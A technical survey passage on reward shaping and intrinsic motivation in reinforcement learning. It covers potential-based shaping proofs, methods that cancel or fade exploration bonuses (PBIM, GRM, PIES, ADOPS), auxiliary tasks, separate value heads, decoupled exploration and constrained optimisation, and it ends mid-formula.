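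A bonus that depends only on the state can still change the ranking of policies, because actions determine which states the agent visits. Malomgré and Simoens correctly observe that the total bonus depends only on which states a policy visits, but they wrongly conclude that it cannot affect the ranking because it does not depend on actions. The 1999 theorem does use a potential that depends only on the state, but the agent receives the change in that potential, not the potential itself.

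The same appendix also describes an agent that gets stuck among rewarded states at the start of a six-state chain and never reaches a task reward of 10 at the end. This is a counterexample to Malomgré and Simoens's proof, though they present it as a pitfall. With the discount factor of 0.99 from their experiments, going back and forth between the first two states has a discounted return of 100, compared with about 13 for walking to the end. Their conclusion would hold if the bonus decayed to zero during training, a condition they mention in the main text.

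### The same as a different first guess

A potential-based term cannot move one policy ahead of another, so any benefit has to come from the way the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out exactly what it does for Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step it adds a fraction of the error

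r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts from some set of estimates and receives the shaping terms. The other receives only the task reward, but each of its starting estimates for a state s is higher by Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same experience and have so far changed their estimates by the same amounts. The second learner's estimates are then still higher by Φ(s), and its next error is

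r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The right-hand side is the first learner's error, including the shaping term. So the next update is the same for both learners, and by induction so is every later one.

The world with A and B shows this in numbers. The shaped learner starts with all estimates at 0. The other starts with 0 for A and 0.5 for both actions in B. Each adds half of every error:

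| Move | Error with shaping | Error with changed starting values |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.45 + 0 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| B back to A | −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0 = −0.2975 | 0.9 × 0.225 − 0.5 = −0.2975 |
| A to B | 0.45 + 0 − 0.225 = 0.225 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.225 |
| B to goal | 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

After the second move, both learners assign a lower value to returning to A than to stepping to the goal, which neither has tried yet. Before they have seen any task reward, the shaping has already made them less likely to loop.

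The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, since adding 0.5 to the estimate for every action in B doesn't change how the actions compare. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules choose actions this way, including always taking the action with the highest estimate and taking it except for an occasional random choice.

This is the purest case of a reward used only as a learning signal. The designer's hint acts as a first guess about the task return, and experience with the task gradually overwrites it. The second learner doesn't receive the hint as a reward. Because the two learners act identically, their behaviour is no evidence that the shaped one wants the shaping reward.

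Poor starting values can still hinder learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, the number of steps needed to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the number grows only polynomially, because each action that turns out worse than expected loses value and the agent moves on to one it has not tried. A high potential in a dead end would draw the agent there until enough poor results had lowered its estimates. The theorem therefore rules out sense 1 but not sense 2, in which the learner fails although the best policy still does the task. Metoyer's bounded drives, which also nearly cancel over an episode, misled learners in this way.

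The obvious choice of potential is the optimal value function. According to Klassen, every optimal value then becomes 0 and the agent has little left to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated this function in grid worlds where a move succeeded 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of −1. They estimated the expected number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Agents learned faster with these potentials than without them.

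Even with a perfect potential, the effectiveness of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They used the exact optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, which makes the shaped reward 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. If all estimates start at 0, the estimate for an optimal action stays at 0 after the agent tries it, the same as for every untried action, so the agent has to try the others before it can tell them apart. If the estimates start slightly below 0, the estimate for the first optimal action the agent tries immediately rises above the rest.

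According to *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), the equivalence requires that the potential is fixed, the learner stores its estimates in a table, and the two learners have the same experience. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls such conditions unrealistically strict and cites work in which shaping provably speeds up agents that learn a model of their environment. A neural network has no table in which a designer can raise the entries for one state. Wiewiora expected that shaping might still have an advantage in continuous state spaces.

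### Why curiosity bonuses do not fit

The fixed potential in the theorem assigns a state the same number on every visit, but a curiosity bonus, like the playroom agent's reward for surprise, shrinks as the agent learns. Forbes and colleagues observe that almost none of the intrinsic rewards in use can be written as a function of a single step.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training. It holds as long as the shaping reward adds γ times a state's potential when the agent arrives and, when the agent leaves, subtracts the potential that state had on arrival. An ordinary curiosity bonus has no such subtraction, so the reward for a surprise is never cancelled.

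One way around this is to define the potential over everything the agent has experienced instead of its current state. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result of this kind by Lidayan and colleagues. If the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, the optimal policy under the shaped reward eventually earns a task return arbitrarily close to the best possible. The share of rooms the agent has ever visited would be such a potential. It cannot exceed one, so its increases must eventually become too small to outweigh the task reward. But the guarantee is approximate and applies only late in training, and most curiosity bonuses do not have this form. Other methods take an existing bonus and correct it.

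### Repaying the bonus

Forbes and colleagues proposed potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its intrinsic rewards as usual until the last step of the episode, when it receives −U / γᴺ⁻¹ instead. Here N is the number of steps in the episode and U is the discounted sum of the intrinsic rewards before the last step. Dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ offsets the discounting of the last reward, so the discounted intrinsic rewards sum to zero over the episode.

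Suppose the agent in the example goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal, with a bonus of 0.5 each time it enters B. Discounted to the start, the bonuses add up to 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.905. The last step has a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729, so cancelling the bonuses there means subtracting 0.905 / 0.729, or about 1.24. If the agent goes straight to the goal, the amount subtracted is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. This leaves only the task return, which is 0.73 for the longer path and 0.9 for the direct one.

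The proof requires episodes to end, because an agent that loops forever never reaches the step where its earlier bonuses are cancelled. It also requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does afterwards, so that later choices can't change the amount to be cancelled for bonuses already received. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, note that most rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much an agent can influence its future, violate the second condition.

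In two small test environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, PBIM kept agents from settling on policies that increased the bonus at the expense of the task. In some cases it also sped up training. One version also subtracts the average bonus at each step, which counters agents' tendency to prolong episodes and so delay the final subtraction of the accumulated bonus.

Generalized reward matching (GRM) can subtract bonuses before the end of the episode. The designer chooses what share of each bonus to subtract at each step from then on, and the shares must add up to the whole bonus by the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues tested a simple version that subtracts each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. For a bonus F, the amount subtracted after D steps is F / γᴰ. With D = 0, the bonus is subtracted immediately, so there is no shaping.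 With D as long as the episode, the method is equivalent to PBIM.

With D = 1, the agent in the example receives 0.5 on entering B and loses 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.556 on its next step. The potential-based term with Φ(B) ≈ 0.556 gives the same rewards. More generally, GRM provably includes every potential-based term that preserves optimal policies. In the small worlds tested, some delays did better than both PBIM and the plain bonus.

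### Fading the bonus out

A designer can also leave the bonus as it is and remove it before training ends, as in policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). PIES came out of a failed attempt by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2015 to turn any advice into a potential by learning a second value function from it during training. They believed this would leave the optimal policy unchanged if the learned potential started at zero.

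Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method can change the optimal policy, because the learned potential depends on the action as well as the state. The shaping terms from time t onwards cancel except for minus the potential of the action the agent takes at t. By then the potential has moved away from zero and differs between actions, so this remaining term can change which action looks best. They repeated the earlier tests, a 20-by-20 grid and a cart that balances a pole, and confirmed that the method speeds up learning when the advice is good. Adding the missing correction preserved the optimal policy, but the advice no longer helped.

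PIES keeps the advice out of the task values and uses it to bias the agent's choice of actions. The bias starts strong and gradually decreases to zero. In the PIES experiments, agents learned faster from good advice and still converged to the optimal policy after misleading advice. The guarantee applies only once the advice is gone, and the agent then needs enough training time to unlearn anything harmful.

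### Correcting only the steps that matter

PBIM and GRM cancel the entire bonus, although much of it may be harmless. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this excludes some bonuses that leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward only doubles that reward. But the bonus's total depends on the agent's actions, so it does not fit PBIM or GRM, which would remove the useful part.

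Their own method, ADOPS, corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is preferable. It keeps separate estimates for the task and for the intrinsic reward. V_E and V_I are the expected task return and intrinsic return from the current state, and Q_E is the expected task return after a particular action. For a step to state s′ with bonus F, the method computes

Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F.

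Ω is the change in the bonus that would make the action exactly as attractive, on both rewards together, as following the policy from that state. There are two cases:

- If the action is worse for the task (Q_E < V_E), the method adds min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall.
- Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus if the action would otherwise look worse than it should.

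In the example with the plain bonus, finishing from B has a task return of 1, while going back to A and then finishing has a task return of 0.81. An agent that does the task well will collect one more bonus of 0.5 from A and none from B. For the step back, Ω = 1 − 0.81 + 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = −0.26. The method subtracts slightly more than 0.26 from the reward for that step, which lowers the combined value of going back from 1.26 to just under 1. For the step from A to B, Ω is 0, and the agent keeps the whole bonus.

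This version needs the values of the optimal policy, which an agent doesn't have while learning. The practical version uses the values of the agent's current policy, estimated by neural networks called critics. Its proof also assumes that the critics are accurate and that training ends only in stable policies. Forbes and colleagues prove the result for exact values and extend it to learned ones by assuming that value learning converges with bounded error. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that the agent would prefer under any mixture of the two policies.

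The stability requirement is mild for an algorithm that keeps trying small variations. The accuracy requirement is harder to meet in the tasks that most need a curiosity bonus, because a critic cannot estimate the task value of a room that no agent has yet reached. The authors acknowledge that the estimates are much better late in training, so they also tested ADOPES, a variant that starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction until it applies fully at the end.

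In return, ADOPS does not require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions, and it can keep the bonus throughout training.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared all of these methods in 2025 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents seldom score consistently without an exploration bonus. The plain bonus was random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching screens that a network has not yet learned to predict. Each run took about 30 hours.

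| Method | Runs | Task result compared with the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 20 | – |
| PBIM, two versions | 1 each | No task reward at all |
| GRM with D = 1, without averaging | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| GRM with D = 1, average bonus subtracted | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower at the end (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
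| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, no significant difference reported |

PBIM failed because of the division by γᴺ⁻¹. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a bonus from the first step grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ before the agent repays it. The agents received penalties of about this size and almost immediately learned to stand still with probability 1. In the earlier tests where PBIM had worked, the longest episode was 640 steps, which gives a factor of about 620 at the same discount. Each version was run only once, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation because the authors found the huge penalties in the runs themselves.

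GRM avoids the explosion when the delay D is short. In single runs with a range of delays, the shortest worked best, and D = 1 was the best of all. But a bonus that was subtracted again on the next step apparently helped the agent less than one it could keep.

PIES did well at first, but its performance fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero at the halfway point, and it never recovered. The agents had not learned to score without the bonus. For this test, Forbes and colleagues faded the intrinsic reward itself, whereas the original method fades a bias on action choice, so the result is not direct evidence against the original. They suspect that PIES's early success came from a smaller bonus suiting this game. ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than the other runs, which supports that explanation.

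The evidence for ADOPES over the plain bonus is modest. The test compared three variants of the method with the same baseline, and a p-value of 0.038 misses the threshold of about 0.017 set by a standard correction for three comparisons. All three variants beat PIES by a wide margin, with p-values below 0.0001. The test also covers only one game. It shows that repaying or removing a bonus can do more harm than good when the agent still needs the bonus to explore. It does not test the proofs, which concern the best possible policies rather than the ones these agents found.

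### What training systems do to the guarantees

The proofs assume that the agent learns from the rewards exactly as the formulas define them. Deep reinforcement learning systems often store, rescale or recompute rewards before learning from them, and a small mismatch with the formulas can bring back the loop that the theorem rules out.

Many systems keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the potential changes after a step is stored, the stored shaping term is out of date. For example, if Φ(B) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the system recomputes the reward for entering B but not the penalty for leaving it, entering B adds 0.72 and leaving still subtracts 0.5. Looping from B then has a return of (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.72) / 0.19, about 0.78, while finishing has a return of only 0.5, so the agent again does better by never reaching the goal.

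Bahrpeyma compares two consistent ways of handling the buffer. The system can store each step with the potentials that applied at the time, which preserves the cancellation along the original path. But each training batch then mixes steps from many versions of the potential, so the critic has to fit a changing target. Alternatively, the system can recompute both potentials in every shaping term with the current version. Each version then defines a valid fixed-potential problem, but the problem changes after every update. Changing the potential only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time reduces both difficulties, but it discards experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

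The difference affects methods already in use. In 2026 Müller and Kudenko had a vision-language model compare stretches of the agent's behaviour, learned a potential from its preferences and updated that potential repeatedly during training. They recomputed the shaping rewards in the buffer after each update and cited the theorem for changing potentials. According to Bahrpeyma, their description does not make clear whether they updated both halves of each shaping term. The guarantee fails if they updated only one half. If they updated both, a different theorem applies from the one they cite.

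Systems without a replay buffer avoid training on stale rewards, but their learning targets still move. A related problem is that when the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, the reward depends on the same estimates it trains. This potential will not be 0 at the end of an episode unless the designer sets it to 0.

Reward normalisation, which many systems use to keep rewards in a convenient range, can also stop the shaping terms from cancelling. Systems usually divide rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary, and this estimate changes during training. If it doubles while the agent is in B, the agent receives 0.45 for entering but loses only 0.25 for leaving. Dividing all rewards by one fixed number avoids this problem. Normalising the task reward and the shaping term separately lets the designer control their relative size, but the divisor for the shaping term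 must still stay constant between entering a state and leaving it.

Clipping, which cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, is worse for methods that offset earlier bonuses with later penalties. It would shrink PBIM's very large final penalty to a size an agent could learn from, but the penalty would then no longer offset most of the bonuses. Forbes and colleagues turned off the usual clipping of game points in their own test for a similar reason. Clipping gives rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 points the same value, which can change the optimal policy even without a bonus.

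## Signals with their own value function or policy

ADOPS uses its separate value estimates to correct the bonus. A designer can also leave the bonus uncorrected and keep it out of the task's value function. The task estimates then predict task reward alone, but the bonus can still influence the agent by three paths:

- **Features.** The early layers of a neural network turn an image into a set of numbers, the features. Later layers use these to estimate values and choose actions. If the bonus helps to train the early layers, it changes the features that the task estimates depend on.
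- **Data.** If the bonus influences where the agent goes, it influences the experience from which the agent learns the task.
- **Actions.** The bonus can directly make an action more or less likely in the policy that the designer judges.

### Auxiliary tasks

An auxiliary task has its own reward or prediction target, and the same network learns it alongside the main task. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih et al., 2016) introduced UNREAL, the best-known agent of this kind. UNREAL extends A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel. A3C's network processes each screen image, combines it with a memory of earlier steps, and computes a policy and a value estimate for the main task. UNREAL trains the same network on three additional tasks.

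Pixel control gives intrinsic rewards for changes in what the agent sees. It divides the central 80 by 80 pixels of the agent's view into 400 cells, and the reward for each cell is the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. For every cell and action, the network estimates the discounted sum of future changes if the agent takes that action and then does whatever changes the cell most. With 17 actions, the network makes 6,800 estimates per step. The agent trains them by Q-learning on a buffer of its latest 2,000 steps. Q-learning can learn about a policy the agent doesn't follow because its target uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent took.

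In reward prediction, the network takes three successive frames and predicts whether the next task reward will be positive, negative or zero. Nonzero rewards are rare, so the agent chooses training examples so that half end in a nonzero reward. A value function trained on this sample would overestimate the return, but the reward predictor can safely train on it because the predictor is used only to improve the features.

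Value replay trains the task's value function a second time on recent experience from the buffer, without favouring rewarded steps.

The whole network then learns by reducing one combined loss, a weighted sum of errors:

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_PC + λ_RP L_RP.

The terms are the ordinary A3C loss, value replay, pixel control summed over all cells, and reward prediction. Value replay and reward prediction each had a weight of 1. Pixel control had a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 in the 3D tests and a lower weight on Atari, where games differ greatly in how much the screen changes.

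This sum differs from training on R + βF, where one policy is trained to maximize both rewards together. In UNREAL, each cell has a separate policy that maximizes change in that cell, and the agent never acts on these policies. If the corridor robot learned this way, its estimates for the cell that shows the lamp would favour pressing the switch forever, but the task policy would receive no reward for pressing it.

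Training on the pixel task can still change the task estimate when both estimates depend on the same feature. Suppose a network has a single feature w, its task estimate is 0.4w, and its pixel estimate is w. At w = 0.5, the task estimate is 0.2, which we assume is correct, while the pixel estimate is 0.5 and should be 1. A training step of size 0.5 on the pixel error raises w to 0.75. This raises the task estimate to 0.3, although the correct value is still 0.2. Training on the task can correct the estimate by lowering the weight from 0.4 to about 0.27. Before the agent has found any task reward, this correction is unnecessary, and training on the pixel task may already be producing features that the agent will need later.

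Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D world with fruit to collect, mazes to learn and opponents to tag. The mean score rose from 54% of a human expert's with A3C to 87% with UNREAL, and the median rose from 45% to 92%. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score ten times as fast. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%, which suggests that a few very high scores raised the mean. These averages come from the three best runs in a search over training settings, so a typical run did worse.

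Each auxiliary task improved on A3C, and combining them helped further. The most informative comparison used three Labyrinth mazes and replaced pixel control with simpler tasks:

- An agent that learned to reconstruct its current view improved faster at first than plain A3C but ended with lower scores.
- An agent that learned to predict the next change in the pixels did better than the one that reconstructed its view.
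- An agent that learned to control the changes did best.

Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction focuses the network on irrelevant scenery, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. Their argument for control uses the example of a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. It has to learn to bring a red object closer, move towards one, or cry until its parents fetch one. These skills are useful for many other goals, but a baby that only learned to reconstruct a red image would not need them. The ranking in the mazes fits this argument, but they did not examine which features the networks had learned in that experiment.

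### When an auxiliary task helps or hurts

Later work showed that features alone can transfer a great deal. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) trained large networks on many auxiliary tasks and then learned to play Atari games with a linear function of the resulting features. This approach performed comparably to established algorithms after about 4 million interactions with the game's reward. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proved that a small number of random auxiliary rewards can produce good features in environments with a suitable structure, and found that rewards that reflect how the environment changes can do better.

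More recent results are mixed. In *NASDAQ* (2026), one auxiliary loss raised average scores by between 7% and 68% on four simulated bodies learning to move, and by less than 1% on a fifth. A second auxiliary loss gave no further gain on average. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) trained its network to predict its own next features, which was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that this extra task keeps useful information in the network when the reward provides little information, and advises practitioners to test it on their own problem.

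According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), auxiliary tasks help most when the target matters for the main task and the agent can't read it directly from its current observation. To predict such a target, the agent has to remember or infer information it might not otherwise learn.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this in small worlds where the hidden information is known exactly. In one, binary digits arrive one at a time. The agent chooses about half of them, and the rest are random. It earns a reward at the end if the resulting number is divisible by 5, so to do well it must track the hidden remainder. Allchin added an extra symbol at each step that named the true remainder 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Some agents also had to predict this symbol as an auxiliary task.

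Agents with the auxiliary prediction task reached 93% of the best achievable score, compared with 90% for agents that only saw the symbol. The prediction task helped more on numbers much longer than those in training, raising the score from 61% to 80%, though results varied widely between the five runs. It also made the remainder easier to read from the network's features. In two simpler worlds, predicting the current digit did not help and could lower the reward. Even an auxiliary task that supplied the true remainder added almost nothing when the agent already learned the remainder from the task reward.

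The weight of the auxiliary task matters as well. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, derived its effect for a linear network that learns from noisy labelled examples instead of rewards. Let ρ be the correlation between the two tasks' output weights, b the weight of the auxiliary loss relative to the main loss, and ε₀ the error without an auxiliary task. For small learning rates, the error on the main task is approximately

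ε = ε₀ × [1 − ρ² b(1 − b) / (1 + b)].

When the tasks are unrelated (ρ = 0), the auxiliary task has no effect at any weight. When they are identical (ρ = 1), the best weight, b of about 0.41, lowers the error by 17%, because the noise in two labels for the same quantity partly averages out. The gain disappears at b = 1, and at b = 2 the error is 67% higher than without the auxiliary task, because the heavier loss also makes the network take larger steps in response to noise. The best weight is the same for every ρ above 0.

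In the model, one network can solve both tasks perfectly, so the model leaves out the harm the tasks cause when they compete. *Wiring Matters* (2026) describes this harm in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. An auxiliary loss taught the network about affordances, the actions that objects in view make possible. When this loss could change the main network, the robots stopped following instructions. A stop-gradient removed the interference by preventing the auxiliary errors from adjusting the shared layers.

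A stop-gradient also prevents the auxiliary task from influencing the policy through the features, so the auxiliary output needs another route to the policy. *Wiring Matters* added a connection that fed the output back into the policy. If the connection's weights started at zero and the network could already do the task without the connection, the weights never grew. The auxiliary task then had only a small effect on training, and the policy did not use its output. Initializing the weights randomly avoided this.

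### Two value estimates that steer one policy

An auxiliary task such as pixel control does not direct the agent's behaviour, so it is of limited use when the agent never encounters the task reward. Exploration bonuses have to influence behaviour. A common compromise is to estimate the task return and the intrinsic return separately but use both to train the same policy.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, made this design popular along with the bonus used in the *Montezuma's Revenge* comparison above. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens that the agent visits and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs,

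F = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²,

where f is the target network and f̂ the predictor. The difference is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more screens like them. Since the target always gives the same output for the same screen, the bonus also avoids much of the attraction to random, unpredictable outcomes known as the noisy-television problem.

The agent has two value heads, which are separate output layers on a shared network. One estimates the task return and the other the intrinsic return. For each action, the agent computes an advantage from each head, which measures how much the return after the action exceeded that head's estimate. It then adds the two advantages, with a weight of 2 for the task and 1 for the intrinsic reward, and makes the action more likely if the sum is positive.

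The corridor shows how little this separation protects the task. Suppose the robot always leaves, γ is 0.9, both rewards have a weight of 1, and the lamp bonus is 0.2. From room B, the task return is 0.9 and the intrinsic return is 0. Pressing the switch once and then leaving has

- a task advantage of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, and
- an intrinsic advantage of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.2.

The sum is 0.11, so the robot becomes more likely to press. The task head's advantage correctly reflects the lower return caused by the delay, but the policy is updated using the sum. If both heads are accurate and use the same discount factor, the two advantages always add up to the advantage for the summed reward. The bonus then influences actions exactly as it would in an agent trained on R + βF. The policy also gathers the data and the heads share a network, so the bonus can still affect behavior through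 all three paths.

Two value heads let the designer treat the rewards differently. Burda and colleagues continued the intrinsic return after "game over", so that an agent would not avoid a risky move towards an unexplored room just because death would end its supply of bonuses. They ended the task return at that point, because otherwise the agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this forever.

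They also used a discount factor of 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. In the corridor, shortening the horizon of the bonus reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. With a lamp bonus of 0.05 and γ = 0.99 for both rewards, the best policy is to press forever. If the bonus has a discount factor of 0.9 instead, pressing forever is worth 0.5 and leaving is worth 0.99. But a robot that is about to leave still gains from one more press, which adds 0.05 in bonus and lowers the task return by about 0.01. This gain and loss balance when the robot presses with a probability of about 0.988 per step. It then presses 82 times on average before leaving, and its task return falls to 0.54.

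In the Atari tests, the design did well on some games where rewards are rare. RND averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. It also scored far higher than the algorithm without a bonus on *Venture* and *Private Eye*, but made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris* and failed to score on *Pitfall!*. Once the agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, because the bonus was still influencing their actions.

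On *Montezuma's Revenge*, when both returns stopped at the end of an episode, a single value head for the sum of the two rewards did slightly better than two separate heads. Burda and colleagues had expected two heads to help even in this case, because the task reward stays fixed while the bonus keeps changing. They kept two heads only so they could treat the rewards differently.

Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) later found the opposite in *RLeXplore*, which compared the two designs on a different game, *Procgen-Maze*, where an agent has to find a goal in a maze. When every episode used the same maze, agents with the task reward alone never reached the goal. Agents with a summed reward reached it occasionally, and agents with two heads did so much more often. When each episode drew one of 200 mazes, two heads again did better than the sum. But agents without any bonus already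 solved about half of those mazes, and the intrinsic rewards did not significantly improve on that.

The two results are compatible if the second head changes how accurately the agent estimates returns but not what it aims for. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) provide evidence for this in *Agent57*, which uses two complete networks instead of two heads. They proved that, under simple gradient descent, training the networks separately is equivalent to training one value function on the summed reward. The split still made learning more stable over a wide range of bonus sizes. They conjecture that a mixture of rewards is hard for one network to estimate when one reward is much rarer, larger or noisier than the other. If so, how much a second head helps would depend on how different the two rewards are in a particular game.

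Agent57 also let the designer reduce the bonus's influence on actions. It learned a family of policies with different bonus weights, some close to zero, and an automatic selector chose one at the start of each episode. The selector learned from the game score alone and also picked the policy for the final evaluation. A policy with a large bonus weight could therefore gather data early in training without being used in the final evaluation. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games.

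### One policy explores and another does the task

Decoupled reinforcement learning gives the bonus no direct part in choosing the final policy's actions. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, first circulated the method in 2021. It trains two policies at the same time:

π_explore maximizes E[Σ γᵗ(Rₜ + βFₜ)]

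π_task maximizes E[Σ γᵗRₜ]

Only π_explore acts during training. The method stores π_explore's steps with their task rewards and trains π_task on them. The designer then evaluates π_task and can discard π_explore. Because the two policies have separate parameters, the intrinsic reward affects π_task only through the data that π_explore collects.

Suppose the exploring robot in the corridor finds the exit a few times but prefers the lamp. The task policy can still learn to leave, because it is trained with a reward of 0 for pressing and 1 for leaving. If the explorer finds the lamp first and never reaches the exit, the task policy has no examples of leaving to learn from.

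Learning from another policy's data has a cost. An actor-critic method adjusts a policy according to how well its actions turn out, so it has to correct for the fact that π_explore chose them. The usual correction multiplies each update by the importance weight

ρ = π_task(a | s) / π_explore(a | s).

If the explorer goes right from B with a probability of 0.05 and the task policy would do so with a probability of 0.9, each step to the right gets a weight of 18. If the explorer presses the switch with a probability of 0.9 and the task policy would do so with a probability of 0.05, each press gets a weight of about 0.06. The task policy then learns mostly from a few heavily weighted steps, which makes its updates erratic. Q-learning doesn't need these weights, but its estimates are unreliable for actions that the explorer rarely takes.

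Schäfer and colleagues tested the method in two small worlds. DeepSea is a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and has to keep moving right, despite a small penalty, to reach a goal in the far corner. Exploration helps with this task. In Hallway, the agent has to walk to a goal and stay there, so further exploration interferes with the task. The table shows task returns, averaged over all of training and five runs, for agents given a bonus for visiting rarely visited states. The Hallway versions have as many empty cells beyond the goal as before it.

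| World | Task reward only | Bonus added | Decoupled, actor-critic | Decoupled, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 10 rows | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, 20 rows | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea, 24 rows | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Hallway, goal 10 cells away | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway, goal 20 cells away | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
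| Hallway, goal 30 cells away | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Neither decoupled version is reliably better than adding the bonus to the reward. Decoupled Q-learning did well in DeepSea but failed in every Hallway. In the longest Hallway, the bonus was harmful, and the decoupled actor-critic recovered only part of the loss. With a different bonus, which rewards failed predictions, the decoupled actor-critic scored 0.97 there, compared with 0.64 for the summed reward. Decoupled agents reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes.

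Decoupling made the size of the bonus matter less, but it still mattered. In the smallest DeepSea, two of the three decoupled algorithms came close to the best return for almost every bonus weight from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway, no algorithm learned much with very small or very large weights. If the bonus is too small, the explorer doesn't find the goal. If it is too large, the explorer has little reason to stay at the goal, so the task policy gets little data on the reward for staying.

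In another test, the explorer received only the intrinsic reward. Its task return in DeepSea stayed low, yet the task policy learned to solve the task from the explorer's data. This is direct evidence that an intrinsic reward can guide learning without shaping the goal of the policy the designer keeps. In Hallway, the same change hurt the task policy because the two policies diverged more.

Drops in the task policy's return often coincided with unstable importance weights, and limiting the size of the weights did not solve this. Schäfer and colleagues got steadier results by penalizing differences between the two policies. They tried pulling the explorer towards the task policy, pulling the task policy towards the explorer, and a combination of both. With the first, the bonus still affects only the data. With the second, the task policy gives up some task return to imitate an agent that pursues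 the bonus, so the bonus can again influence the task policy's actions.

### A bonus under a task constraint

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) adjusts the influence of the bonus according to its effect on the task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from a strict rule. The agent should maximize the combined return, but only among policies that earn the highest possible task return:

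maximize J_sum(π) subject to J_task(π) = max J_task.

The bonus can then affect only the choice between policies that are equally good at the task. In the corridor, even a single press would break the rule, because it delays the exit.

The agent can't apply this rule directly, since it doesn't know the highest possible task return. EIPO therefore trains two policies, π_mix for both rewards and π_task for the task, and uses the return of π_task as a stand-in for the maximum. It replaces the strict rule with an adjustable weight α, so that π_mix in effect trains on

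(1 + α)R + F,

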